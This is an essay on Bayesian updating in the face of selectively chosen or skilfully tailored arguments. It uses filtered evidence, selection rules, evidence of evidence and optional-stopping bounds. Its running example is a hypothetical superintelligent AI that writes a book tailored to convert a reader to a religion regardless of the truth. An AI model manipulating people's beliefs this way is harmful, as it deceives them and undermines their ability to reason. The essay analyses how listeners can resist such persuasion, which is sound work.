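# Arguments made to be more convincing than expected, and how to update on them

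## A thought experiment: books written to convince a particular reader

An argument may persuade because its conclusion is true and it shows why, or because the arguer is skilled. Listeners often can't tell which, so careful ones discount an argument according to the skill and motives of its source. But an arguer might be capable enough to make a compelling case for any conclusion and to predict how large the discount will be. Can such an arguer always be more convincing than the listener expected, and what should the listener believe afterwards? These are questions in Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and studies how evidence should change them.

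On 5 October 2011, a user named "irrational" presented the puzzle as a story in *On self-deception*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In the story, a superintelligent AI knows tricks of argument that no human has thought of. A reader asks it for a library with one book for each major religion and one for atheism. The AI tailors every book to this reader, so that he would very likely believe its thesis if he read it, even though he starts out opposed and knows the book is there to manipulate him. The reader throws fair dice to choose a book, gets the one on Zoroastrianism, reads all of it as he had committed to do, and becomes a Zoroastrian.

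A sceptical friend then objects that the AI wrote the book to convince him whether or not Zoroastrianism is true. The convert replies that he once read a book on Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. He says its author also started from the conclusion and left out the other side, yet the theorem is true. The friend says that if the dice had picked Zeus, the convert would now believe in Zeus. The convert agrees and says he would then be wrong. He also grants that the atheist book would turn him back into an atheist, but he won't open it because he believes Ahura Mazda, the Zoroastrian god, would punish him and because he now considers the book misleading.

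The post's author wanted to show that a person can deceive himself on purpose and remain mentally consistent. Philosophers dispute the definition of self-deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes it in general terms as acquiring and keeping a belief despite strong contrary evidence because one wants to have it. Much of the discussion under the post was instead about what the reader should believe after finishing the book, a question that takes a little probability theory to answer.

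### Credence, odds and expected evidence

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The reader's credence in Zoroastrianism before he opens the book is his prior, and his credence afterwards is his posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

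The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the reader's prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 turns those odds into 1,000 to 99, so his posterior is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves him at 1%.

The convert applies the rule to the dice. If Ahura Mazda exists, he might interfere with the throw so that the reader picks the right book, so the pick is evidence for Zoroastrianism. The reasoning has the correct form, but the evidence is weak. Suppose there are twenty books, so that a fair throw picks the Zoroastrian one 5% of the time, and that Ahura Mazda would fix one throw in ten if he existed. The chance of the pick is then 14.5% if he exists, which is 2.9 times the chance if he doesn't, and the reader's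 credence rises from 1% to just under 3%.

Bayes' rule has a consequence that matters more for the library. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay of 2007: a reasoner's average expected posterior must equal the prior. The proof takes two steps. Let H be the hypothesis and E an observation that may or may not occur. H can be true together with E or together with its absence, so

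P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and by the definition of conditional probability

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how probable the reasoner thinks it is. With more than two possible observations, the sum has more terms but the result is the same.

A reasoner can therefore expect a small chance of a large rise in credence only alongside a large chance of a small fall. Take the reader at 1% again, and an observation with a 50% chance of occurring if H is true and a 0.05% chance if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so seeing the observation would raise his credence to 91%. But he should expect to see it only about once in 182 tries, and when he doesn't, his credence falls to roughly 0.5%. His average credence over all the tries is still 1%. Yudkowsky's example of people ignoring this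 constraint comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers treated both an evil life and a good life as proof of witchcraft, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good.

The reader of the library seems to violate the same theorem. Suppose he is 90% sure that the Zoroastrian book will leave him with a credence of 99% or more. His expected posterior is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, about 89%, while his prior is 1%. If his credences obey the probability axioms, he can't hold both figures and also expect to reach the 99% by updating with Bayes' rule. One commenter concluded that the author had just described an irrational person. The author replied that the reader's low present credence and high expected future credence are different quantities. They are, but the theorem limits how far apart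 they can be.

### What the commenters disagreed about

One commenter replied to the convert that if the reader is certain beforehand that the book will be incredibly compelling whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, then finding it incredibly compelling should not shift his belief at all, because the likelihood ratio of that observation is 1. If his belief does shift, he must have underestimated the AI. His false belief about the AI's skill has then deceived him, and he could not have planned this, since nobody can knowingly underestimate something. Another participant pointed out that if the best available book for a religion held only weak arguments, this would count against the religion.

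The author found it hard to accept that the book's contents could matter so little. The first chapter contains some actual evidence that the reader had never considered, so the author thought the reader should surely raise his credence a bit, then again at the second chapter, and so on. A commenter replied with an example about a coin that is either fair or biased so that heads come up twice as often as tails. You tell a servant to toss it a million times and then find, somewhere in the record, a short sequence that is 1.58 times as probable on the biased coin as on the fair one. The servant reports heads, heads, tails, heads. You should not multiply your odds by 1.58, even though the sequence has the required ratio (8/81 against 1/16) and you did not know in advance which sequence the servant would report, because the servant was almost certain to find such a sequence with either coin. How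 much the report should change your odds depends on the selection rule, which is how the servant chose what to show.

The author's better objection was that truth and persuasiveness are not independent, because even a very intelligent AI finds it easier to argue for something true. This is plausible, and it makes the book some evidence, but how much depends on the gap between the AI's success rates with true and false theses. If it succeeds 99% of the time with true theses and 90% of the time with false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and a reader who gave the thesis a 1% chance would raise that to about 1.1%. The author later tried to widen the gap by requiring the AI to argue for every true proposition in a logically valid way and to use as few tricks as possible. Under that rule, if exactly one religion is true, the probability that a book's argument is valid equals the probability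 that its religion is true. This would help a reader who could tell a valid argument from a good imitation, but the AI in the story is very good at imitations.

Other commenters doubted that knowing about evidence is the same as having it. One cited a short paper by the philosopher Brandon Fitelson, *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Learning that a playing card is black is evidence that it is the ace of spades, and its being the ace of spades would prove that it is an ace, but learning that it is black leaves the probability of an ace at 1 in 13. Similarly, the reader's advance knowledge that every book holds strong evidence favours no religion over the others, so perhaps the actual evidence for Zoroastrianism should still shift his beliefs when he reads it. The same commenter then noticed a difference. Learning that the card is the ace of spades rules out every other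 spade, whereas a reader who has finished the Zoroastrian book should still expect the other books to be about as strong. The analogy doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a reader who expects the book to contain strong evidence has to ask what else he expects to be strong.

One commenter tried to express the effect of expectations as a formula. Let R be the strength the reader finds in the book's evidence and E(r) the strength he had expected and already allowed for. He should multiply his odds by R/E(r). If he expected 1,000 and found 1,000, his odds stay the same; if he found 3,000, they triple, and if he found 500, they halve. The commenter was not sure what kind of average E(r) should be, so the formula is only a sketch. The author thought the AI could exploit it, because the AI can estimate what the reader expects better than the reader can estimate what the AI will produce,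 and so can make every book more convincing than he expected. Allowing for more does not help, because the AI can predict how much he will allow for. The author pictured the two adjusting to each other forever, with the reader's credence converging either to zero or to something positive. The author argued that it cannot be zero, because no religion should have a prior of zero, and that the AI can exploit any positive credence that remains.

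A commenter replied that this changes the problem. In the original story the AI was only a very clever arguer, and now it was also trying to exceed the reader's expectations. It is not clear that anything could do this every time in realistic circumstances. One can stipulate it anyway, but the commenter thought that doing so would hide the interesting question about evidence of evidence behind a familiar kind of mind-reading paradox. The commenter compared it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor has already filled some boxes with money according to its forecast of which ones the player will take. The participants left open whether the power to exceed every expectation is impossible or only strange, and what a reader should do about an arguer who has it.

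### Three senses of "convincing"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "convincing", which can refer to an argument's strength as evidence (the likelihood ratio), its felt convincingness (how compelling it seems to the reader), or the resulting change in credence (the distance from prior to posterior).

An argument's strength as evidence, the change it makes to a reader's credence, and how convincing it feels can vary independently. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 takes a reader from 1% to 91%, but takes a reader already at 99% only to 99.999%. An argument may seem just as good on a second reading, but as one commenter observed, that reading should hardly change anyone's credence. Good writing can also make an argument feel more convincing without adding any evidence. Another commenter would rather hear the truth from a child than from an orator with the same evidence, because the orator's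 skill makes the evidence harder to measure.

How well an argument's felt convincingness tracks its strength depends on the listener and the arguer. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot produce a convincing case. A case that feels convincing is therefore some evidence that its conclusion is true. If convincing cases for falsehoods are easy to produce, the listener is being convinced by the wrong things. The library is an extreme instance of this, with an arguer who has far more than ordinary resources.

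If we distinguish how convincing a book feels from how strong it is as evidence, the claim that a predictably compelling book should change nothing means that a reader who is certain in advance how convincing the book will feel gets no evidence from that feeling, so his credence should not change. There are also two ways a book might exceed his expectations. It might feel more compelling than he predicted, or it might leave him with a higher credence than he predicted, and being able to do one every time doesn't obviously mean being able to do the other.

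A commenter made a related distinction between the kinds of reader the book might convince. If the reader is an ordinary human, the AI may be exploiting biases, and there is no paradox, because nobody assumes that ordinary human reasoning is consistent. If the reader is an ideal Bayesian with unlimited memory and speed, the story is impossible, because such a reasoner has already considered every argument the book could contain and is unaffected by rhetoric. An ideal reasoner with physical limits lies somewhere between. The commenter suspected that the library would show this limited reasoner's thinking to be inconsistent, and did not find this much more surprising than the same result for humans.

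### Argument and alteration

A book that reliably installs a belief seems more like a machine than an argument. One participant compared reading it to stepping into a booth that modifies the brain, and another to pressing a button marked with the belief one wishes to acquire. Later suggestions in the thread were cruder, and included threats of eternal torture and electric shocks whenever the reader began to reason properly. All of these might change the reader's credence, but none would do so by providing evidence about whether Zoroastrianism is true.

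The distinction matters because conservation of expected evidence applies only to credences that change by Bayesian updating. A perfectly coherent person may walk into the booth with a credence of 1% and fully expect to walk out with 99% without violating the principle, because the booth doesn't work by showing him evidence. He may even have a good reason to go in. One commenter imagined a Zoroastrian Inquisition that has excellent lie detectors and punishes anyone who doesn't believe. That would give him a reason to want the belief without making it more likely to be true.

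The boundary is harder to find for a book, since the text reaches the mind through reading in either case. A commenter suggested testing whether the reader's mind is still intact by asking if his prior opinion about the book's bias affects how confident he ends up. The test gives two answers for the convert. If the text is held fixed, a more suspicious reader would presumably have finished it less convinced, so the convert's suspicion did make a difference. But the AI wrote the text to account for his suspicion. It would have written a different book for a more suspicious man, who would have ended up just as devout, so in that sense the suspicion made no difference.

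## What a selected argument is evidence of

If a book persuades its reader with evidence, rather than by altering his brain, Bayes' rule applies and the reader has to work out what he has observed. He has learned some facts, and also that an arguer who could have written many different books chose to present only these facts. The facts may support a conclusion even if the arguer's choice of them is evidence against it.

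Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond. The listener can't look inside. The arguer may not lie, but he needn't tell everything he knows. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the listener raises her credence at every true statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes. Her information is filtered evidence, meaning true information that reached her through a selection rule.

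Yudkowsky answers that she should condition on the fact that this arguer, following some selection rule, said that the box has a blue stamp. That can have a very different likelihood ratio from the fact that the box has a blue stamp.

### The same report under different rules

His simplest example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds of the heads bias, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How probable is the heads bias now?

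If the reporter decided to announce flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any of them, the listener can treat the three heads as if she had watched them herself. The odds double three times to 8 to 1, so her credence in the heads bias is 8/9, or 89%. If the reporter instead always names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds then double three times and halve seven times, ending at 1 to 16, so her credence is 1/17, or 6%. Zack Davis works out both figures in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay.

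A third reporter wants to make the coin look biased to heads. If there are at least three heads, he picks three of them at random and names them. Otherwise he says nothing. The heads-biased coin produces three or more heads 99.7% of the time, and the tails-biased coin 70.1% of the time. With either coin, he is as likely to name flips 4, 6 and 9 as any other three. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.997/0.701, or 1.42, and her credence rises only to 59%. His silence would have been much more informative, because it would have meant there were at most two heads and lowered her credence to about 1%.

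Small details of the rule matter too. If this reporter names the first three heads instead of a random three, the listener can infer that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were all tails, and her credence falls to 1/9.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, shows that the room behind it is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, and chooses at random when there are two, then he opens door 2 half the time when the money is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of switching. If he opens door 2 on every show regardless of what is behind it, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant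 should stay. Yudkowsky thinks the standard version confuses people because they update on the room being empty but not on the host's decision to open that door.

In *On self-deception*, a servant searches a million tosses for a short run that is 1.58 times as probable on a biased coin as on a fair one. This is an extreme case of selection. If he had read out the first four tosses, and they had been heads, heads, tails, heads, the listener should have multiplied her odds that the coin was biased by 1.58. But a million tosses contain 250,000 separate blocks of four, and the chance that a fair coin produces that run in none of them is below 1 in 10^7000. She does learn the order of a few tosses from his report, since he might have named another run with three heads and a tail, but she learns almost nothing about whether the coin is biased.

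All these answers assume that the listener knows the reporter's rule. Davis points out that selective reporting will never mislead a Bayesian who knows the rule, but can badly mislead one who has it wrong. A listener who mistakes the second reporter for the first ends up at 89% when she should be at 6%. The error can grow without limit as the number of flips increases. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. If a reporter announces only those tails, and the listener trusts her to be impartial, the coin can seem extremely biased to tails even though the reporter never lies. Davis therefore says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because a listener can correct for selection she knows about.

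If only one reporter is biased, the listener may notice that her reports differ from everyone else's. Davis worries more about filters that many honest people share. He imagines a city where people lose friends and promotions if they report more than one fact favorable to the rival faction for every three favorable to the local one. People there may say only true things, but comparing their reports will not reveal the filter, because they all apply the same one.

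### Comparing the case with what the arguer would otherwise have shown

These examples all follow one rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(the arguer shows this case | the claim is true) / P(the arguer shows this case | the claim is false)

A listener needs to estimate what case this arguer would have made if the claim were true and what case it would have made if the claim were false. The actual case supports the claim when it is more typical of the first situation than of the second. This is a more exact form of the formula in the library thread, which divided the strength of the evidence by the strength the reader had expected.

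A weak case should therefore lower belief. Suppose the diamond box could have any of ten independent signs, each of which appears on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones, and the seller mentions every sign he finds. If a buyer with a credence of 50% happened to see only the blue stamp, and learned nothing about the other signs, her credence should rise to 60%. If the seller mentions only the blue stamp, the other nine signs must be missing, and her credence should fall below 4%. He would have to mention five signs to bring her back to 50%, and six to bring her to 69%.

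The same thing can happen when arguments vary in quality, unlike the signs in that example, which are either present or absent. A toy calculation in *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on the website gwern.net, gives each argument a quality score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The arguer shows his best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are better than the average argument for a true claim, and if he had picked them at random, their joint likelihood ratio would be 2.34. But the listener also learns that every argument the arguer held back scored below 1.07. An argument does so 54% of the time if the claim is true and 73% of the time if it is false, so each one held back multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. The ratio for the same four arguments is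 therefore 1.29 if he had six to choose from, which still supports the claim, and 0.40 if he had ten, which is evidence against it.

In a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan applied the idea to everyday life, advising people who are sent an article in favour of a claim to ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than they would have expected, and to lower their credence if it is weaker. He writes that a brilliant friend regularly sends him links that support "social justice", and that he now thinks less of the movement because it probably has little merit if even this friend can't defend it well.

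One of Caplan's readers objected that people virtually never present the best case they can, least of all on social media, where they post mainly for status and to signal which side they are on. This is a good objection to Caplan's example, because a weak link is strong evidence against a view only if the sender was looking for the best argument and would probably have found it. The same reader noted that a study weaker than most can still raise your credence in a view if you had not expected any study to support it.

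Another reader complained that under Caplan's method the most brilliant people would be the least effective at convincing him, because he expects so much of them, and that the same link might raise his credence if a fool had sent it. This is odd but consistent. If learning of the friend's support raises your credence from 10% to 30%, and his weak link then lowers it to 20%, the exchange as a whole has still raised it. The reader proposed thinking better of the view and worse of the friend, which may well be the right description of where you end up.

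With an arguer as capable as the library's AI, a failure is far more informative than a success. If the AI produces a compelling book 99% of the time for a true religion and 95% of the time for a false one, a compelling book raises a reader's credence in the religion from 1% to only about 1.04%. A book that fails to compel him is five times as likely if the religion is false as if it is true, so it would lower his credence to about 0.2%, though he should expect a failure only about one time in twenty.

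A commenter in the library thread compared the book to a friend's report that he has seen a UFO. Either the friend is a liar or there was a UFO, and the report makes both more likely, by amounts that depend on what you believed before. If you were already certain that he is a liar, that fully explains the report, so the report doesn't make a UFO more likely. In the same way, an argument may be brilliant because its conclusion is true or because the arguer is skilled, and if you were already certain of the skill, the argument's brilliance isn't evidence for the conclusion.

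The effect is large even if you are far from certain that the arguer is a genius. Suppose an ordinary arguer makes a compelling case for half of all true claims and 5% of false ones, while a genius makes one for every claim, true or false. If you know that the arguer is ordinary, a compelling case has a likelihood ratio of 10. If you think there is an even chance that he is a genius, the ratio is only 1.43. The case then barely raises a 1% credence in his claim, to 1.4%, but it raises your credence that he is a genius from 50% to 95%.

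### Proofs, truths that are easy to argue for, and blanket dismissal

Under this rule, we can still trust a mathematical proof even if someone paid the mathematician to find it. A false claim has no valid proof from true premises, so the probability of being shown one if the claim is false is zero, however hard the author searched and whatever his motives. The convert was therefore right to trust his book on Gödel's theorem.

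A listener who finds no mistake in an argument may have missed one. Suppose she misses the mistake in one flawed proof out of every thousand. If a source can always prove a true claim, and shows her whatever attempt it made, then an apparent proof from it has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Now suppose an arguer writes a thousand flawed proofs with unrelated mistakes and can tell which ones she would accept. There is a 63% chance that she would accept at least one, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. She checks as carefully as before, but the arguer has selected for the mistakes she misses. Her checking protects her only to the extent that the arguer can't predict which mistakes those are.

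The thread's author also answered the UFO comparison with his point that truths are easier to argue for. If UFOs appeared mostly to liars, he argued, you could not ignore a liar who reported one. The rule already allows for this because it uses separate probabilities for true and false claims, but you still need to find out how much the truth helps an arguer of a given skill. As dkl9's remark about ordinary arguers implies, the same case usually counts for more when it comes from a less skilled arguer, because he could make such a case for fewer false claims.

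More skill at arguing doesn't always reduce the advantage of arguing for the truth. If the seller of the diamond box may mention only signs that are really there, the most he can do is find them all, and more skill than that doesn't help him. The library's AI has no such limit, since it may use any words that work on its particular reader. So how far a listener should discount an argument depends on what the arguer was free to choose from as well as how skilled the arguer is.

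People who learn about selection rules can also misuse that knowledge. Yudkowsky warns against saying "that argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it", because this would let people dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Listeners discount a filtered argument because of what they infer about evidence they haven't seen. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has usually taken a side already and knows that side's best arguments, so she has no reason to think the arguer is hiding new ones. The uncomfortable fact still counts as evidence, just as a blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond. Someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question for the first time has much more reason for caution.

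Ignoring an argument completely also assumes that the arguer would have been exactly as likely to make it if the conclusion were false. That may be nearly true of the library's AI, but it is rarely true of a columnist or a salesman. The listener needs some reason to believe it in each case, even if the real selection rule would be very hard to compute.

Hearing from an opponent is one way to find out what an arguer has left out. Courts rely on this because, in theory, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less useful when a question has many sides and answers that neither party has thought of. He adds that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five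 minutes. The creationists' case is much weaker than one would expect if they were right, so hearing it is evidence for natural selection.

### Evidence that there is evidence

The reader of the library knew before he opened the book that it contained strong evidence. Philosophers have argued about what such knowledge is worth. Richard Feldman introduced the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" in a 2007 discussion of religious disagreement. As Tal and Comesaña recount in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, he imagined a theist and an atheist who each have a private insight they can't communicate. Each knows the other has one, and Feldman thought this knowledge gave each some evidence for the other's view.

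Fitelson's *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (2011) argues against the slogan with the black playing card from the library thread. In the full version, John knows which card it is, so learning that it is black doubles the chance that he knows it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Fitelson also rejects the weaker principle that the indirect and direct evidence must together support the claim. Suppose John knows Joe's age. Joe's full head of white hair makes it more probable that John knows Joe is over 35, and being over 35 makes a man more likely to be bald, but the two facts together don't suggest that Joe is bald.

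Tal and Comesaña reply that the card example refutes only one reading of the slogan. News that the card is black is evidence that John has a particular piece of evidence, the ace of spades. It is not evidence that he has conclusive evidence of an ace, because 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as 4 in 52. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* defeats this second reading too, using a case that depends on a selection rule, in which someone shows John the card only if it is the ace of spades. News that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has any evidence for an ace, but the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13.

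He also says that, when the existence of the evidence would itself support the claim, the slogan holds as long as the news that pointed to the evidence does not make the claim less probable once you know whether the evidence exists. The card example violates this condition. If John has no evidence, the card isn't the ace of spades, which leaves 3 aces among 51 cards, and learning that it is black leaves 1 ace among 25. Everyday testimony usually satisfies the condition. If the head of your department has announced a meeting for tomorrow but a reliable colleague is confident that it is today, he probably knows something you don't. You should take today's meeting more seriously even before you hear what he knows.

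Tal and Comesaña proposed a principle of their own. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, argues that two published objections to it fail, but offers a counterexample that he thinks succeeds. The library is a fairly easy case whatever the best general principle is, because it fails Roche's first requirement. The AI can write a compelling book for any religion, so Zoroastrianism gets almost no support from the existence of a compelling Zoroastrian book or from advance news of it.

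The reader still could not have known the particular arguments in advance, but one commenter in the thread held that they make no difference. He argued that they support Zoroastrianism only by showing that it has a compelling case, and that the reader already knew it would have one and that the AI could produce an equally compelling argument against each of them. Another commenter replied that the book might refute a premise on which all the other books rely. The reader would then expect less of those books, which would seem to favor Zoroastrianism. The first commenter answered that the reader should update on such a book, because it would be more compelling than expected, but that the books in the story were equally strong.

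The second commenter then noticed that "equally strong" has two meanings. It might mean that each book would convince someone who didn't know about the AI or the other books. In that case, one book can still lower a reader's opinion of the rest, and the story leaves open how far his credence should move. Or it might mean that each book remains compelling after the reader has correctly accounted for how the AI wrote it. But the story was supposed to pose the question of what he should believe then.

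## Can every argument be more convincing than expected?

The library story's author believed that the AI could make every book more convincing than the reader expected, however much the reader allowed for its skill. This is impossible if the expectation is the reader's own and he is a coherent listener (his credences obey the probability axioms and he updates by Bayes' rule). A coherent listener can think it very likely that the next argument will exceed his expectation, but he can't be certain of it. The more likely he thinks it is, the less he can expect the argument to move him.

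### What it means to exceed an expectation

Before a listener hears an argument, her expected posterior is the average of the posteriors she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The argument is more convincing than expected if her actual posterior is higher than this average. The average equals her prior, by conservation of expected evidence, so by this definition any argument that raises her credence is more convincing than expected.

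"More convincing than expected" can also mean that an argument's likelihood ratio is higher than the average ratio she expected. This test is stricter. If a small chance of a ratio of 1,000 raises her average to 6, an argument with a ratio of 2 would raise her credence but still be weaker than she expected.

Neither kind of excess can have probability 1. Let X be the posterior or the likelihood ratio, and let m be the listener's expectation of X. If she were certain that X would be greater than m, then X − m would be positive in every case she considers possible, so its average would be positive too. But the average of X − m is m − m, which is zero. (If she thinks the arguer might produce a conclusive proof, her expected likelihood ratio is infinite, and nothing exceeds that.)

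The proof uses no facts about arguments, so it also applies to how convincing an argument feels to her, if she can put a number on that. For the same reason, the pupils in a class can't all score above the class average.

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian could choose a hypothesis and design an experiment certain to raise her credence in it. They gave conditions under which she can't.

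### Frequent small gains and rare large ones

An argument can still be more convincing than expected most of the time. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and believes that the arguer always finds a good case for a true claim and finds one for a false claim nine times in eleven. She expects a good case with probability 10/11. A good case has a likelihood ratio of 11/9 and raises her credence to 55%. If the arguer finds no good case, the claim must be false, and her credence falls to zero. Her average posterior is 10/11 × 0.55 + 1/11 × 0 = 0.5, which equals her prior. The argument is therefore more convincing than she expected ten times in eleven, even though she reasons correctly.

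The gain is small because it is so likely. Suppose she starts at a prior p and thinks there is a probability s that she will end at q or higher. Her average posterior is then at least s × q, even if every other possible posterior is zero. Since the average is p, s × q can't be more than p, and so

P(posterior ≥ q) ≤ p/q.

This is Markov's inequality applied to a credence. If a listener at 50% is 99% sure of ending at or above some higher figure, that figure can be at most 50.5%. A listener at 1% can assign a probability of at most 1/99, or about 1%, to ending at 99% or more. The reader who was 90% sure that the Zoroastrian book would bring him to 99% had a probability 89 times that limit.

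The p/q limit applies to true and false claims taken together. If the claim is true, the arguer may still be certain to succeed. In the example with the eleven cases, a true claim always raises the listener's confidence to 55%. An arguer who knows that his claim is true can predict this exactly, but the listener can't, because she doesn't know whether it is true. Similarly, a mathematician who tests a true conjecture on one whole number after another will find every result slightly better than she expected.

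The limit is much tighter for false claims. Statisticians call strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis "misleading evidence". *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) explains that, for a fixed sample size, the probability of observing it is at most the inverse of its strength. This is because each case an arguer might make with a likelihood ratio of at least k is at least k times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The total probability of all such cases can't be more than 1 if the claim is true, so it can't be more than 1/k if the claim is false.

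For a listener to go from 1% to 99% confidence, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If the claim is false, the chance of such a rise is therefore at most 1 in 9,801. An arguer who succeeded with every true claim and one false claim in 9,801 would exactly reach both this limit and the overall limit of 1 in 99, since 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/9,801 = 1/99.

Ordinary statistical evidence misleads less often than 1/k. The statistician Richard Royall showed in 2000 that in large samples the highest probability of misleading evidence is usually Φ(−√(2 ln k)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When k is 8, this is 2.1%, compared with 12.5% for 1/k. But an arguer who can choose what kind of case to make doesn't have to use large random samples, so 1/k is the safer figure for a listener.

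The algebra behind the 1/k limit also helps answer a question from the library thread. One commenter there suggested that the reader multiply his odds by R/E(r), the strength he finds divided by the strength he expected, but didn't know what kind of average E(r) should be. If a claim is false, the average likelihood ratio of the case a listener will see is 1, because each ratio P(case | true)/P(case | false) is weighted by P(case | false), and the products add up to 1. (The average is lower if some cases could appear only for a true claim.) To work as a likelihood ratio, R/E(r) must also average no more than 1 when the claim is false, so E(r) has to be at least the average strength of the case this arguer would make for a false claim.

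### An arguer who keeps trying

An arguer might produce one argument after another and stop as soon as one works. This doesn't remove the limit on the chance of convincing the listener, because each failure lowers the credence from which the next argument has to start. If the attempts were independent, a 1% chance of success on each would make success nearly certain over a thousand attempts.

A listener at 1% should expect to see the earlier observation, with its likelihood ratio of 1,000, only about once in 182 tries. If the arguer's first attempt to find such an observation fails, her probability drops from 1% to 0.5%. A second attempt then has only a 1 in 332 chance of success, and success would raise it to 83% instead of 91%.

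The general proof needs one more step than the proof for a single argument. Suppose the arguer has n arguments and stops when the listener's credence first reaches q, or when he runs out. At every point, her expectation of any later credence equals her present credence, so her average credence when he stops is still her starting credence, p. Her credence is then at least q if he succeeded and at least zero if he didn't, so the chance that he succeeds is at most p/q. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for an endless supply of arguments as for a single one.

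This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains it with a gambler who starts with $1, bets at fair odds and never risks more than she has. Whatever her strategy, the chance that she ever reaches $c is at most 1/c. If a claim is false, its likelihood ratio behaves like the gambler's money, so the chance that a listener's odds are ever multiplied by k is at most 1/k.

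Pruss (2012) reaches a related conclusion by treating a series of experiments as one large experiment. An experimenter's credence in a true hypothesis need not approach 1, since the experiments may become less and less informative. But if she has the likelihoods right, that credence can't be certain to approach 0.

Statisticians call the arguer's tactic optional stopping, and it defeats some methods. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true, and many researchers treat a value below 0.05 as significant. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that a researcher who keeps sampling and recalculating will eventually get a p-value below 0.05 even if the hypothesis is true. This doesn't work on someone who uses likelihood ratios, because the stopping rule makes the observed data more probable under both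 hypotheses without changing the ratio.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until the number of heads is two standard deviations from the average, and gets there on toss 10,000 with 5,100 heads. The p-value is just under 0.05, but the likelihood ratio favours a fair coin by nearly 11 to 1 over a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) analyses this procedure and finds that it is sure to produce the deviation but unlikely to produce a large likelihood ratio against the fair coin. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Royall as saying that if an unscrupulous researcher's favourite hypothesis is wrong, "the chances are good that he will be eternally frustrated".

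Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated such a researcher. They tossed a fair coin up to 500 times. After each toss they calculated the likelihood ratio for a coin that lands heads 65% of the time against a fair coin, and they stopped if it reached 20. It did so in 4.2% of 10,000 runs, which is within the 5% limit. When they replaced the 65% with whatever bias best fitted the tosses so far, the ratio reached 20 in 22.5% of runs. The limit therefore protects a listener only if the arguer can't revise his hypothesis to suit the evidence.

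Part of any shortfall comes from overshooting the target ratio. In an example from *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017), each patient who recovers doubles the likelihood ratio and each who doesn't divides it by four. If an experimenter wants a ratio of at least 6, the ratio has to go from 4 to 8, so his chance of reaching his target if his hypothesis is false is 1/8 rather than 1/6.

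The listener also has to hear about the failures, or allow for the ones she doesn't hear about. Shafer and colleagues warn that a reported p-value is not legitimate if the experimenter might have stayed silent had he disliked the result. Similarly, suppose an arguer tests a thousand arguments in private and shows her only the best. The limits still hold if she correctly accounts for how he chose it, but not if she treats it as his only attempt.

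### Infinitely many possibilities

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld found an exception. If there are infinitely many possible observations, the proofs need an extra axiom, countable additivity, which lets us add the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to get the probability that one of them is true. Some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, have rejected this axiom and required only that we can do this for finitely many possibilities.

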